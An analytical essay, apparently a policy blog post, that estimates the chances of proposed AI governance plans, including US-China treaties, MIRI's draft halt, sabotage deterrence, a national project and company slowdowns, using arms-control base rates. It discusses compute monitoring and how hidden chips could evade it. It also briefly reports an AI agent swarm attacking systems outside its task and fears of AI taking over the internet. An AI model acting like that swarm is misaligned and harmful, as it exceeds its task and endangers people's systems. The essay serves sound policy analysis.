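| Each admits the other's inspectors to its data centres | 4 of 10 caps between great powers | 25–50% |
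| Together they account for about 99% of AI chips | 5 of 8 declarations of chemical weapons were apparently complete | 40–70% |
| Both make their companies publish nearly all AI research | 0 of 10 caps | 2–10% |
| The deal lasts ten years | 3–9% of caps end each year | 40–75% |

The first range also covers the American legislation that Plan A needs, because the record counts only agreements that later took effect.

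The closest precedent for the third feat is the Chemical Weapons Convention. Eight of its members declared stocks of chemical weapons. Libya and Syria left some out, and Western governments say that Russia did too, which leaves five. Chips should be easier to count in one way, because a handful of companies make them and record who buys them. In the story, governments first trace every buyer of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents (the H100 is a standard AI chip from Nvidia) and then every owner of more than about 2,800. They can't trace about 1% of sales, mostly because of smuggling. Satellite images reveal half of those chips, and the governments offer cash and amnesty for the rest.

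Of the things Plan A requires, publication has the weakest historical support. None of the ten caps required either side to explain publicly how it built its weapons, which gives a rate of about 5% after correcting for the small sample. The nearest precedent is probably nuclear fusion. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union released secret research on controlled fusion, but by then they knew that a working reactor was a long way off. AI research, by contrast, already earns money for the companies that would have to publish it.

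The plan needs companies to publish their research, because publication is how regulators and rival companies would notice dangerous work and how Chinese companies would catch up, which is much of what Beijing would gain from the deal. A weaker version, in which companies show their research only to inspectors, would be easier to achieve but wouldn't help Chinese companies catch up.

### Combining the rates

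Multiplying the low ends of all five ranges gives about 0.002%, and multiplying the high ends gives 0.4%. Both are too low, because the rates for inspection and publication come from treaties in general, and two governments frightened enough to sign this one would be more willing than most to carry it out. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs an AI safety organisation, as first thinking that the plan needed too many unlikely things to go right, then deciding that this only showed how hard the problem was.

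Suppose each of the three feats after signature has a 70% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded. That figure is a guess, and a generous one for the publication step. Plan A then has a 1–5% chance of getting started, and about a 0.5–3% chance of getting started and lasting ten years.

The authors are more hopeful. Five of the six gave estimates of the chance that Plan A happens, ranging from 3% to 15%. Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate, as Lawfare noted when it interviewed him, and by late July 2026 the team's range was 5–20% for Plan A or something like it. These figures don't assume a shock, so they are further from the record than they look.

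One good reason for the gap is that the twelve shocks were mostly single events, so governments had time to lose interest. AI could keep producing alarming incidents, each worse than the last. If so, the top of the 3–15% range for signature fits better than the middle.

The authors' other estimate is close to the historical rate. Friedman reports that they see roughly a 48% chance of the deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, which is equivalent to a 6.3% chance of failing each year. The six caps between rivals ended at a rate of 5.5% a year. If serious impairment also counts as failure, the INF Treaty failed when Russia began testing the banned missile, and New START failed when Russia suspended its participation. That removes 14 of the 109 years and leaves six failures in 95 years, which is also 6.3% a year. The match is partly luck, since one more failure would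 raise the rate to 7.4%, but the authors don't seem to have been too optimistic about how long a deal would last.

### Finding the chips and watching them

Most of the tools for checking an AI agreement work on computing power. A United Nations (2025) brief on verifying frontier AI calls this one of the most promising approaches. It describes two ways to do it, controlling where the hardware goes and changing its design so that it can report on or limit its own use. Engineers have proposed several versions:

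- **Location checks.** A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the answer. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be less than 300 km away. If servers in several places do this, a smuggled chip will be hard to pass off as one still in its registered data centre.
- **Traffic limits.** To train a large model, thousands of chips have to exchange huge amounts of data continuously. Answering users' questions takes much less traffic between chips. A device that limits the traffic can therefore let a data centre serve customers while making large training runs impractical.
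- **Re-running samples.** A developer saves sealed snapshots of a model during training, along with the data used. Inspectors choose a stretch at random, repeat it on their own machines, and check that they arrive at the next snapshot. A developer who trained something else will be unable to produce snapshots that match.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped to write the plan, estimates that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready. Friedman is less confident. He points out that, by the project's own assessment, many essential systems don't exist, and core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. Yet the story goes from prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. The two accounts differ less than they seem, because the deal's first year relies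 on crude methods such as sales records and visits. But all training also stops that year, and companies would want to end that halt more than any other part of the deal.

These tools also leave out much of what governments might want to limit. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects severe political obstacles to regulating AI in mobile devices such as weapons. Plan A avoids this problem by limiting the training of powerful models and leaving most military uses alone.

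A government could still hide some chips. Alexander estimates that 1.5% of chips would escape tracking, and reports the team's calculation that a secret project would need more than a decade to turn them into a decisive advantage. The AI Futures Project gives such a project less than a 10% chance of staying hidden and moving fast enough to win, and concludes that cheating wouldn't be worthwhile. A commenter on the group's blog objected that China could gain just by signing, because the deal slows America down, and could also run a secret project. That is a reason to expect some cheating, though a secret project matters much less when the legal projects are a hundred times larger.

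Better monitoring makes cheating harder but also reveals more to the other side, a trade-off that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects to what governments would learn about everybody else, since optical taps in the data centres would let them read what passes through. The plan would guarantee consumers privacy by forbidding companies to keep their queries, but the critique calculates from the plan's caps that only about 0.1% of computing power would have any protection. At most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide would have full protection and 100 million partial protection, compared with 100 billion that would have none.

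The reply was that surveillance would be worse under every alternative except a complete shutdown, and that Plan A would still work with much more private use. If that is right, planners should allow more private use, since doing so would remove an objection without weakening the plan much.

### Do both governments want it?

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that China will accept an agreement mainly because it is behind. Krier, a policy commentator, thought the plan had no real explanation of China's motives. The reply says that the status quo is terrible for China, that its leaders will realise this as American AI pulls ahead, and that an enforced tie would then be better for Beijing than losing.

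The LessWrong critic doubts that China's leaders will see it this way. China's AI models were perhaps eight months behind America's in July 2026, but China led in batteries, drones, industrial robots and electricity generation. A confident, rising power might not accept one of the most intrusive agreements in history to prevent a defeat it doesn't expect. The authors conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but added that the United States would then have more.

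At any given time, only the country that is behind wants a deal. A deal is most likely when the two are roughly level, or when both think that winning would be as dangerous as losing. The United States and the Soviet Union were roughly level when they signed missile limits in 1972, whereas only the United States had the atomic bomb when the Baruch Plan failed.

Friedman adds that Chinese leaders could understand the danger and still prefer a weaker AI industry that they control. He also criticises the plan for assuming that America would become able to direct its industry as China does, and that China would become as open to auditors as America is. In his view, fear doesn't give a government abilities that it lacks. The historical record partly supports him. The Soviet Union did come to accept foreign inspectors, but only after Gorbachev had decided that secrecy was hurting the country, and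 the first inspections covered a few military sites, not the whole of a fast-growing industry.

Plan A needs the two countries to control the chip supply jointly, which is particularly difficult. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* is hopeful about cooperation on AI, but describes how American export controls confirmed Chinese officials' belief that China should not rely on any other country in sectors that matter to national security.

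The critique's most original objection is that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In the story, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns while it works. American regulators want to ban the technique and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents shout and threaten each other over the phone until Xi gives in. The critic argues that governments sign agreements partly to avoid bargaining like this. The authors replied that they had debated how much structure to include, and that even a loose arrangement would be better than what exists now.

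Past treaties partly support the critic. SALT I and the ABM Treaty shared a standing commission where officials could raise complaints in private, and the INF Treaty, START I and New START each had one. These commissions were forums for discussion and could not outvote either government. Adding one to Plan A would be easy, and based on these precedents, the US and China would probably expect it. The rules would be harder to settle, because a missile treaty lists what it bans, while regulators under Plan A would have to keep deciding which new kinds of research are too dangerous.

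### The MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a California nonprofit whose researchers think superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. In November 2025, it published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence until it can continue safely, and sets no end date. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join.

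The draft has three main parts. It bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of the estimated total for GPT-4, which was released in 2023. It requires owners to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into sites that an international body monitors. It also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI systems.

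The 16-chip limit makes sense given the training cap. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so 16 of them running at full speed would take about two years to reach the cap. A thousand hidden chips would reach it in 12 days. Plan A's threshold for tracking owners is about 175 times higher than MIRI's because Plan A only has to prevent a hidden project from overtaking legal projects that are still advancing. Under a halt, a small secret project could become the most advanced in the world.

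| Feat | Record | Range |
|---|---|---|
| The US and China sign a binding limit within three years of a shock | 1 of 12 shocks | 3–15% |
| International inspectors can visit any suspicious site | At most 13 of 128 agreements, and never used under the chemical weapons ban | 2–10% |
| They find nearly every cluster of more than 16 chips | A harder version of the 5 in 8 for chemical weapons | 20–50% |
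| Research towards superintelligence stops in every capable country | 0 of 10 caps | 2–10% |
| The halt lasts 20 years | 3–9% of caps end each year | 15–54% |

The 20 years is an assumption, since nobody knows how long it would take to make superintelligence safe. The third range is a judgement.

Multiplying the high ends gives 0.04%. If each of the three middle feats has a 70% chance instead, as in the calculation for Plan A, and the halt has a 6.3% chance of failing each year, the result is 0.3–1.4%. That is about half the figure for Plan A, entirely because MIRI's plan needs 20 years instead of 10. But using 70% for both plans favors MIRI's, because inspection anywhere is rarer than inspection at declared sites.

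MIRI's draft goes furthest beyond its precedents in three places, one of which is its choice of countries to restrain. Its model for inspections, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, mainly restrains countries without nuclear weapons, whereas the draft would put the most restraint on the two leaders in AI, the US and China.

IAEA inspectors check nuclear material where its owners keep it, whereas MIRI's draft would make owners move their equipment to monitored sites. The inspectors look for missing amounts of about 8 kg of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb. Someone could hide a shipment of 17 chips in a van.

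Limiting research is the plan's third requirement and its weakest point. The old American controls on encryption, which the draft cites, covered only exports. The ABM Treaty came closer. It banned developing and testing missile defences based at sea, in the air or in space, but allowed laboratory research. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the treaty that would have allowed it to test space-based defences. Missile defence tests are also much easier to detect than work on a new algorithm, which a few people can do with a whiteboard and some rented chips, so inspectors would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and spies.

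MIRI's researchers can't easily drop the research ban from the agreement, because better algorithms reduce the computing power that a dangerous model needs. After enough progress, a cluster of 16 chips might be sufficient for such a model, and the rest of the agreement would stop working. The researchers concede that the political will for the agreement doesn't exist yet. They think the agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025, but warn that advances in AI could weaken it.

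### Slowing down or stopping

The two groups of planners mostly agree about the danger. Plan A is sympathetic to a shutdown, which it says might be better than its own proposal, and it admits that a shutdown's simpler rules would be harder for regulators to get wrong. It rejects a shutdown because it expects one to collapse before anyone has solved the safety problem. Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, doubts that Plan A would work as written but thinks attempting it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop altogether.

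The choice between the two plans therefore depends heavily on how long agreements last. If an agreement has a 6.3% chance of ending each year, it has a 52% chance of lasting 10 years, 27% of lasting 20 and 14% of lasting 30. Astral Codex Ten uses the same argument to explain why Plan A moves as fast as it safely can. Its examples are START I and New START, which together lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years. If alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) takes 30 years, the record favours neither plan.

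However, a collapse would probably be worse under Plan A than under a halt. In the story, the world has about 280 million H100-equivalents in 2029 and 60 billion in 2034, roughly 200 times as many. If the deal broke down in 2034, the race would restart with all those chips. Tom Davidson, another critic of the plan, calls this the dry tinder problem.

One proposal is "mutually assured compute destruction". China would build its new data centres in Canada and America would build its own in Mongolia, so that each country's data centres would be within reach of the other's forces. If either side broke the deal, both would lose the new chips. The ABM Treaty is a partial precedent. It kept both superpowers' cities open to attack on the theory that neither would then start a war, and it lasted 30 years.

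The comparison has two weaknesses. Friedman points out that nuclear forces can survive a first strike and hit back, which removes the temptation to strike early, whereas a data centre that is easy to destroy is also tempting to seize or sabotage. The LessWrong critic adds that radar can show whether missiles are in the air, but experts would disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous, so a president might order the data centres destroyed by mistake or for reasons unrelated to AI. Canadians and Mongolians would also have to agree to host the data centres. Zvi quotes a reader who can't see Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres placed there because America could easily attack them, though Zvi thinks the money could persuade the voters.

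Plan A's advantage over a halt is smaller than it looks from the percentages. Plan A is perhaps twice as likely to last as long as it needs to, but if it fails after five years, the race that follows could be faster than the one it stopped. The five years would still have some value if researchers had used them to make AI safer.

### Where the talks stand

In November 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gave up anything it wanted. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) proposed building on the agreement by starting an official dialogue on military AI and putting AI on the agenda of a leaders' summit.

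AI became a possible topic for Trump and Xi in 2026. Before one of their summits, R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* welcomed talks but urged Washington to sign nothing, arguing that formal agreements between great powers can constrain whichever side honours them. The two countries held a summit on 24 September 2026. Discussing AI at a summit is useful, but the treaties in the historical record took teams of negotiators months or years of work on a particular text.

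Expert forecasters also disagree about whether governments will restrict advanced models even at home. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, those who expect early restrictions point to new European powers that took effect in August 2026 and to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, which they take as a sign that AI has reached a dangerous level. Those who expect late restrictions argue that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release, and that companies' voluntary restraint makes government action seem less necessary. If governments do usually wait for release, that is a problem for Plan A and MIRI's draft, because both would control models during training.

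Friedman suggests starting with much smaller steps. The two countries would notify each other of large projects, run common tests for a few dangerous abilities, set up crisis hotlines, and let inspectors visit declared civilian data centres under agreed conditions. These steps resemble what rivals have done before, so their chances are much better, though none would stop a race to superintelligence. They could shorten a later negotiation, as the voluntary guidelines of 1984–85 did for the convention on nuclear accidents.

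The best guess was that a US-China agreement would take four years once both governments are alarmed. If the alarm came in January 2027, the treaty would be ready for signature in early 2031. That is more than a year after Plan A requires it, and in Plan A's scenario, superintelligence would already have arrived.

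## What do they say about plans that do without one?

Other plans need no agreement with China, so they don't have to wait for a treaty. Their first steps look easy because governments already spy and hire contractors, and companies already make promises, but most of the difficulty comes later.

### Sabotaging a rival's project

Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States and China to deter each other from racing to superintelligence by standing ready to disable each other's projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A government would start with espionage, then quietly use insiders or hackers to spoil a rival's training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centres' cooling or power supply, and as a last resort bomb them. They argue that this standoff is already the default and needs no lengthy treaty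 talks.

Mutual assured destruction deterred governments from using nuclear weapons, but not from building them. The sabotage plan has to deter building, so the relevant record is the history of attacks on nuclear programmes. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a government attacked, or considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. Governments did so more often when the target was very autocratic, had fought them before, or had opposing foreign policy interests. China fits much of that description, but their data would exclude it because it has nuclear weapons.

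These are the best-known attacks, including some after 2000.

| Target | Attacker | What happened to the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy water plant in occupied Norway, 1943–44 | Britain, Norway, United States | Germany built no bomb, but its army had already lost interest in 1942 |
| Iraqi reactor, 1980–81 | Iran, then Israel | Iraq began a larger, secret programme |
| Iranian power reactors, 1984–88 | Iraq | Work stopped, and Russia later finished one |
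| Iraqi programme, 1991 | United States and allies | Inspectors dismantled it after the war |
| Syrian reactor, 2007 | Israel | Syria did not rebuild it |
| Iranian centrifuges, about 2009–10 (the Stuxnet virus) | Widely attributed to the United States and Israel | Iran replaced about 1,000 broken machines |
| Iranian enrichment plants, June 2025 | Israel and the United States | Heavy damage, but at the end of 2025 inspectors could not account for about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium |

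Only the Syrian strike ended a programme without a wider war or inspectors. That is a rate of 1 in 7, or 19% under the Jeffreys rule. Germany is the only great power in the table, and its attackers were already at war with it. None of the targets had nuclear weapons.

The threat of an attack can also be enough to deter a country. American officials considered attacking the Soviet programme in the late 1940s, China's in 1963–64 and North Korea's in 1994, and Indian officials considered attacking Pakistan's in the 1980s. All four countries went on to build the bomb, though North Korea froze its plutonium production for eight years under a deal that promised it fuel and reactors. The same correction raises the rate from 0 in 4 to 10%. Some of these threats were never made openly, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to state clearly what it would do, which might make threats more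 effective.

Data centres may also be easier to attack than enrichment plants. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building it above ground, by the paper's estimate, and could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Hackers could corrupt the training data, and since training runs are unpredictable anyway, the owner might blame bad luck. In that case the attack would not deter the owner, who would try again.

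A government that succeeds once has to keep succeeding. If the threat has a 90% chance of holding each year, it has only a 35% chance of holding for ten years in a row. The time to react could also shrink because, according to the paper, AI systems doing AI research could compress a decade of progress into a year. At that speed, a warning that once gave ten months to act would give one.

The plan also involves treaties. It calls for some openness about what happens inside data centres, and for formal understandings, modelled on the ABM Treaty, that neither side will fortify its data centres. These are limits between rivals, so the historical record of such limits applies to them too.

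Some evidence already suggests that the threat of sabotage is weak. Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies across the industry were beginning to use AI to build its own successors, an early form of the process that fear of sabotage should deter.

Multiplying three rough estimates gives the plan about a 0.2–7% chance of success. The chance that each side notices a dangerous project in time is perhaps 30–60%, which is a judgement. The chance that the threat makes a great power hold back is 2–15%, a range around the corrected 10%. The chance that the standoff then lasts ten years is 40–75%, if it lasts as often as caps between rivals do.

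### An American national project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has proposed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the government would start such a project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that a lead of one or two years, instead of one or two months, would leave time to make the system safe.

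The chance that the US government leads a project through contracts is 15–40%, close to the 28% rate at which it controlled past inventions. The project would then have to stay ahead. Some famous Cold War technologies and one later technology give an idea of how long leads last.

| Technology | First | Next rival | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years |
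| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 3 years |
| Nuclear-powered submarine | United States, 1955 | Soviet Union, 1958 | 3½ years |
| Intercontinental missile | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 15 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Stealth aircraft in service | United States, 1983 | China, 2017 | 34 years |

Four of the six leads lasted at least two years. However, a national project would first have to triple America's lead over China, which is perhaps eight months, to two years. Better security would help, since Soviet spies at Los Alamos shortened the American lead in atomic bombs. But Hendrycks and colleagues point out that many of the top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, and that the site would be easy to spot by satellite and vulnerable to attack. A range of 20–60% seems fair.

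A lead doesn't automatically bring power. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. People who want a national project expect superintelligence to be far more decisive than the bomb was. If they are right, the project's success depends on what the government does with superintelligence.

There is no close precedent for that decision. The US government took over eight industries and gave six of them back within five years. Its emergency powers have lasted longer, and dozens of the national emergencies that presidents have declared since 1976 are still in force, the oldest from 1979. The chance that a government uses a decisive advantage with restraint and later gives it up might be 40–75%, but this is mostly guesswork, because controlling an industry such as the railways never offered a government the chance to rule the world.

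Multiplying the three ranges gives about 1–18%. This estimate leaves out whether anyone can control the system, which past cases can't show. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would accept a risk above 10%, more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

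The national project and the sabotage plan also undermine each other. The better the threat of sabotage works, the less likely an American project is to finish.

### A slowdown led by companies

*Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote in early September 2026 that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards. On 12 September Amodei called in an essay for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay within nine hours.

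Besides AI's growing role in building its successors, Amodei was worried by an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents.
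2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Altman said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. By November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that evaluators had started work at Anthropic. He also proposed a law that would include speed limits to stop AI from taking over AI research completely, and said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following its principles voluntarily. He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

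Admitting evaluators was the easy part, since someone still has to act on what they find. Amodei compares evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Citigroup's main bank had supervisors like this before the 2008 crisis, and the government still had to rescue the company. Supervisors can tell a regulator that a bank is taking too much risk, but someone then has to make the bank stop.

The second step is much harder. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and President Trump's opposition as obstacles. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, the statements were a bid to shape regulation in their favour. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should police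 itself, noting that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

Six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. According to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, the plaintiffs treat the leaders' public support for slowing down as an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, and Altman had said safety work did not have to wait for one.

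The Defense Production Act may offer a way around the problem. Its provision for voluntary agreements gives companies a defence against antitrust claims, and the government used it during Covid to let medical suppliers coordinate.

The lawsuit suggests another reference class, cartels, in which companies agree to hold back production. The economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed studies of cartels and found that they last about five years on average, though many collapse within a year. So competitors can restrain each other for years, even without courts to enforce the deal. But cartels hold back production because it raises their profits. A slowdown might also raise profits if it let AI companies spend less on computing power. It would then be more likely to last, and the subscribers would have a better case.

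The other limit is time. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two spent on safety could greatly reduce the risk. But he argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, or Chinese projects will overtake them. If that lead is eight months, they can't take even one extra year. He wants export controls on chips partly to preserve that lead.

For high-value technologies, the chance that leading developers delay the work for six months is 15–40%. Public support from four rival companies and OpenAI's decision in August to slow development of its Astra model over cybersecurity concerns are reasons to estimate above the bottom of that range. A reason for caution is that Berg's 1974 letter named the experiments biologists should stop, while the AI companies had not yet agreed on what "slow" means.

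### What if the others don't stop?

In October 2026, Scott Alexander published *Against SURA*. The initials stand for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", the view that companies should stop building dangerous AI, and their employees should quit, whatever anyone else does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarises the argument:

1. A global pause would be best, and people should work for one, but it probably won't happen.
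2. Many of the good outcomes therefore come in a world without a pause, where the most careful companies need to be in front.
3. If careful companies stop and careful employees quit, they sacrifice those outcomes for a slightly better chance of a pause.

The record supports the first claim, but whether it supports the second depends on the later steps. In Alexander's fallback, careful companies build powerful AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safe, and release it just before a less careful rival catches up. They would have to be ahead, judge correctly when to stop, and use the time well. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month, far shorter than the eight months that American companies might have together or the year or two that Amodei wants.

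Vitalik (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* that this amounts to racing. He thinks careful companies and jingoistic ones end up reasoning the same way: powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, and so we must build it first. Alexander replied, in a passage quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), that his first choice is still a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies.

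Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one company stop its largest training runs, define the pause in its own terms, and move the affected staff to safety work and products. If no other company followed, it would resume. Irving doubts that a promise to pause if others do is any easier to get than a unilateral pause, because a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions.

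Physicists tried something similar in 1939, when Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues in America to withhold results on nuclear chain reactions from journals. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and the Americans gave up within weeks. They tried again in 1940, after the war had started, and succeeded. They lost very little from the failed attempt. An AI company has more to lose from a month's pause, but it can limit the loss by ending the pause if nobody follows.

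### The plans side by side

Most of these plans aim to gain time, so one way to compare them is by their average delay, which is the chance of success times the length of the delay.

| Plan | Chance of success | Delay if it succeeds | Average delay | Main harm if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.5–3%, after an alarming incident | 10 years | 0.6–4 months | The race restarts with far more chips |
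| MIRI's draft treaty | 0.3–1.4%, after an alarming incident | 20 years | 0.7–3 months | A country that cheats takes the lead |
| Sabotage | 0.2–7% | 10 years | 0.2–8 months | War between nuclear powers |
| National project | 1–18%, if anyone can control the system | None | None | China races harder or attacks, or one government gains unchecked power |
| Company slowdown | 15–40% | 6 months | 0.9–2.4 months | Companies lose part of their lead |

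The averages for the first two plans would be lower if they included the chance that no alarming incident happens. They also leave out the time gained from a treaty that collapses early. Even so, the plans that buy time have surprisingly similar averages, because the company slowdown is many times more likely to succeed than a treaty but buys only a small fraction as much time.

The value of an extra month also depends on the problem to be solved. Six months may be enough to fix a known fault in a model, but not to solve a research problem that takes ten years. If alignment is that hard, long delays should count for more than they do in the averages.

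With the averages this close, the harm from failure matters more. Sabotage could have the highest average delay, but it could also start a war between two nuclear powers. If it raised the chance of such a war by one percentage point, even an average delay of eight months would have to be worth more than that added risk, and the middle of the range is much lower than eight. A failed national project could also leave the world worse off than no project, because China would have started a crash programme in response.

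Of these plans, a company slowdown does the least damage if it fails, and some of what it builds would survive. Evaluators who already work inside American laboratories would know what an inspector needs to see, and a treaty would need people like that. Sabotage and a national project would make a treaty harder to reach. China has little reason to open its data centres to a government that is looking for ways to disable them, or to accept a cap from one that has just announced that it intends to win the AI race.
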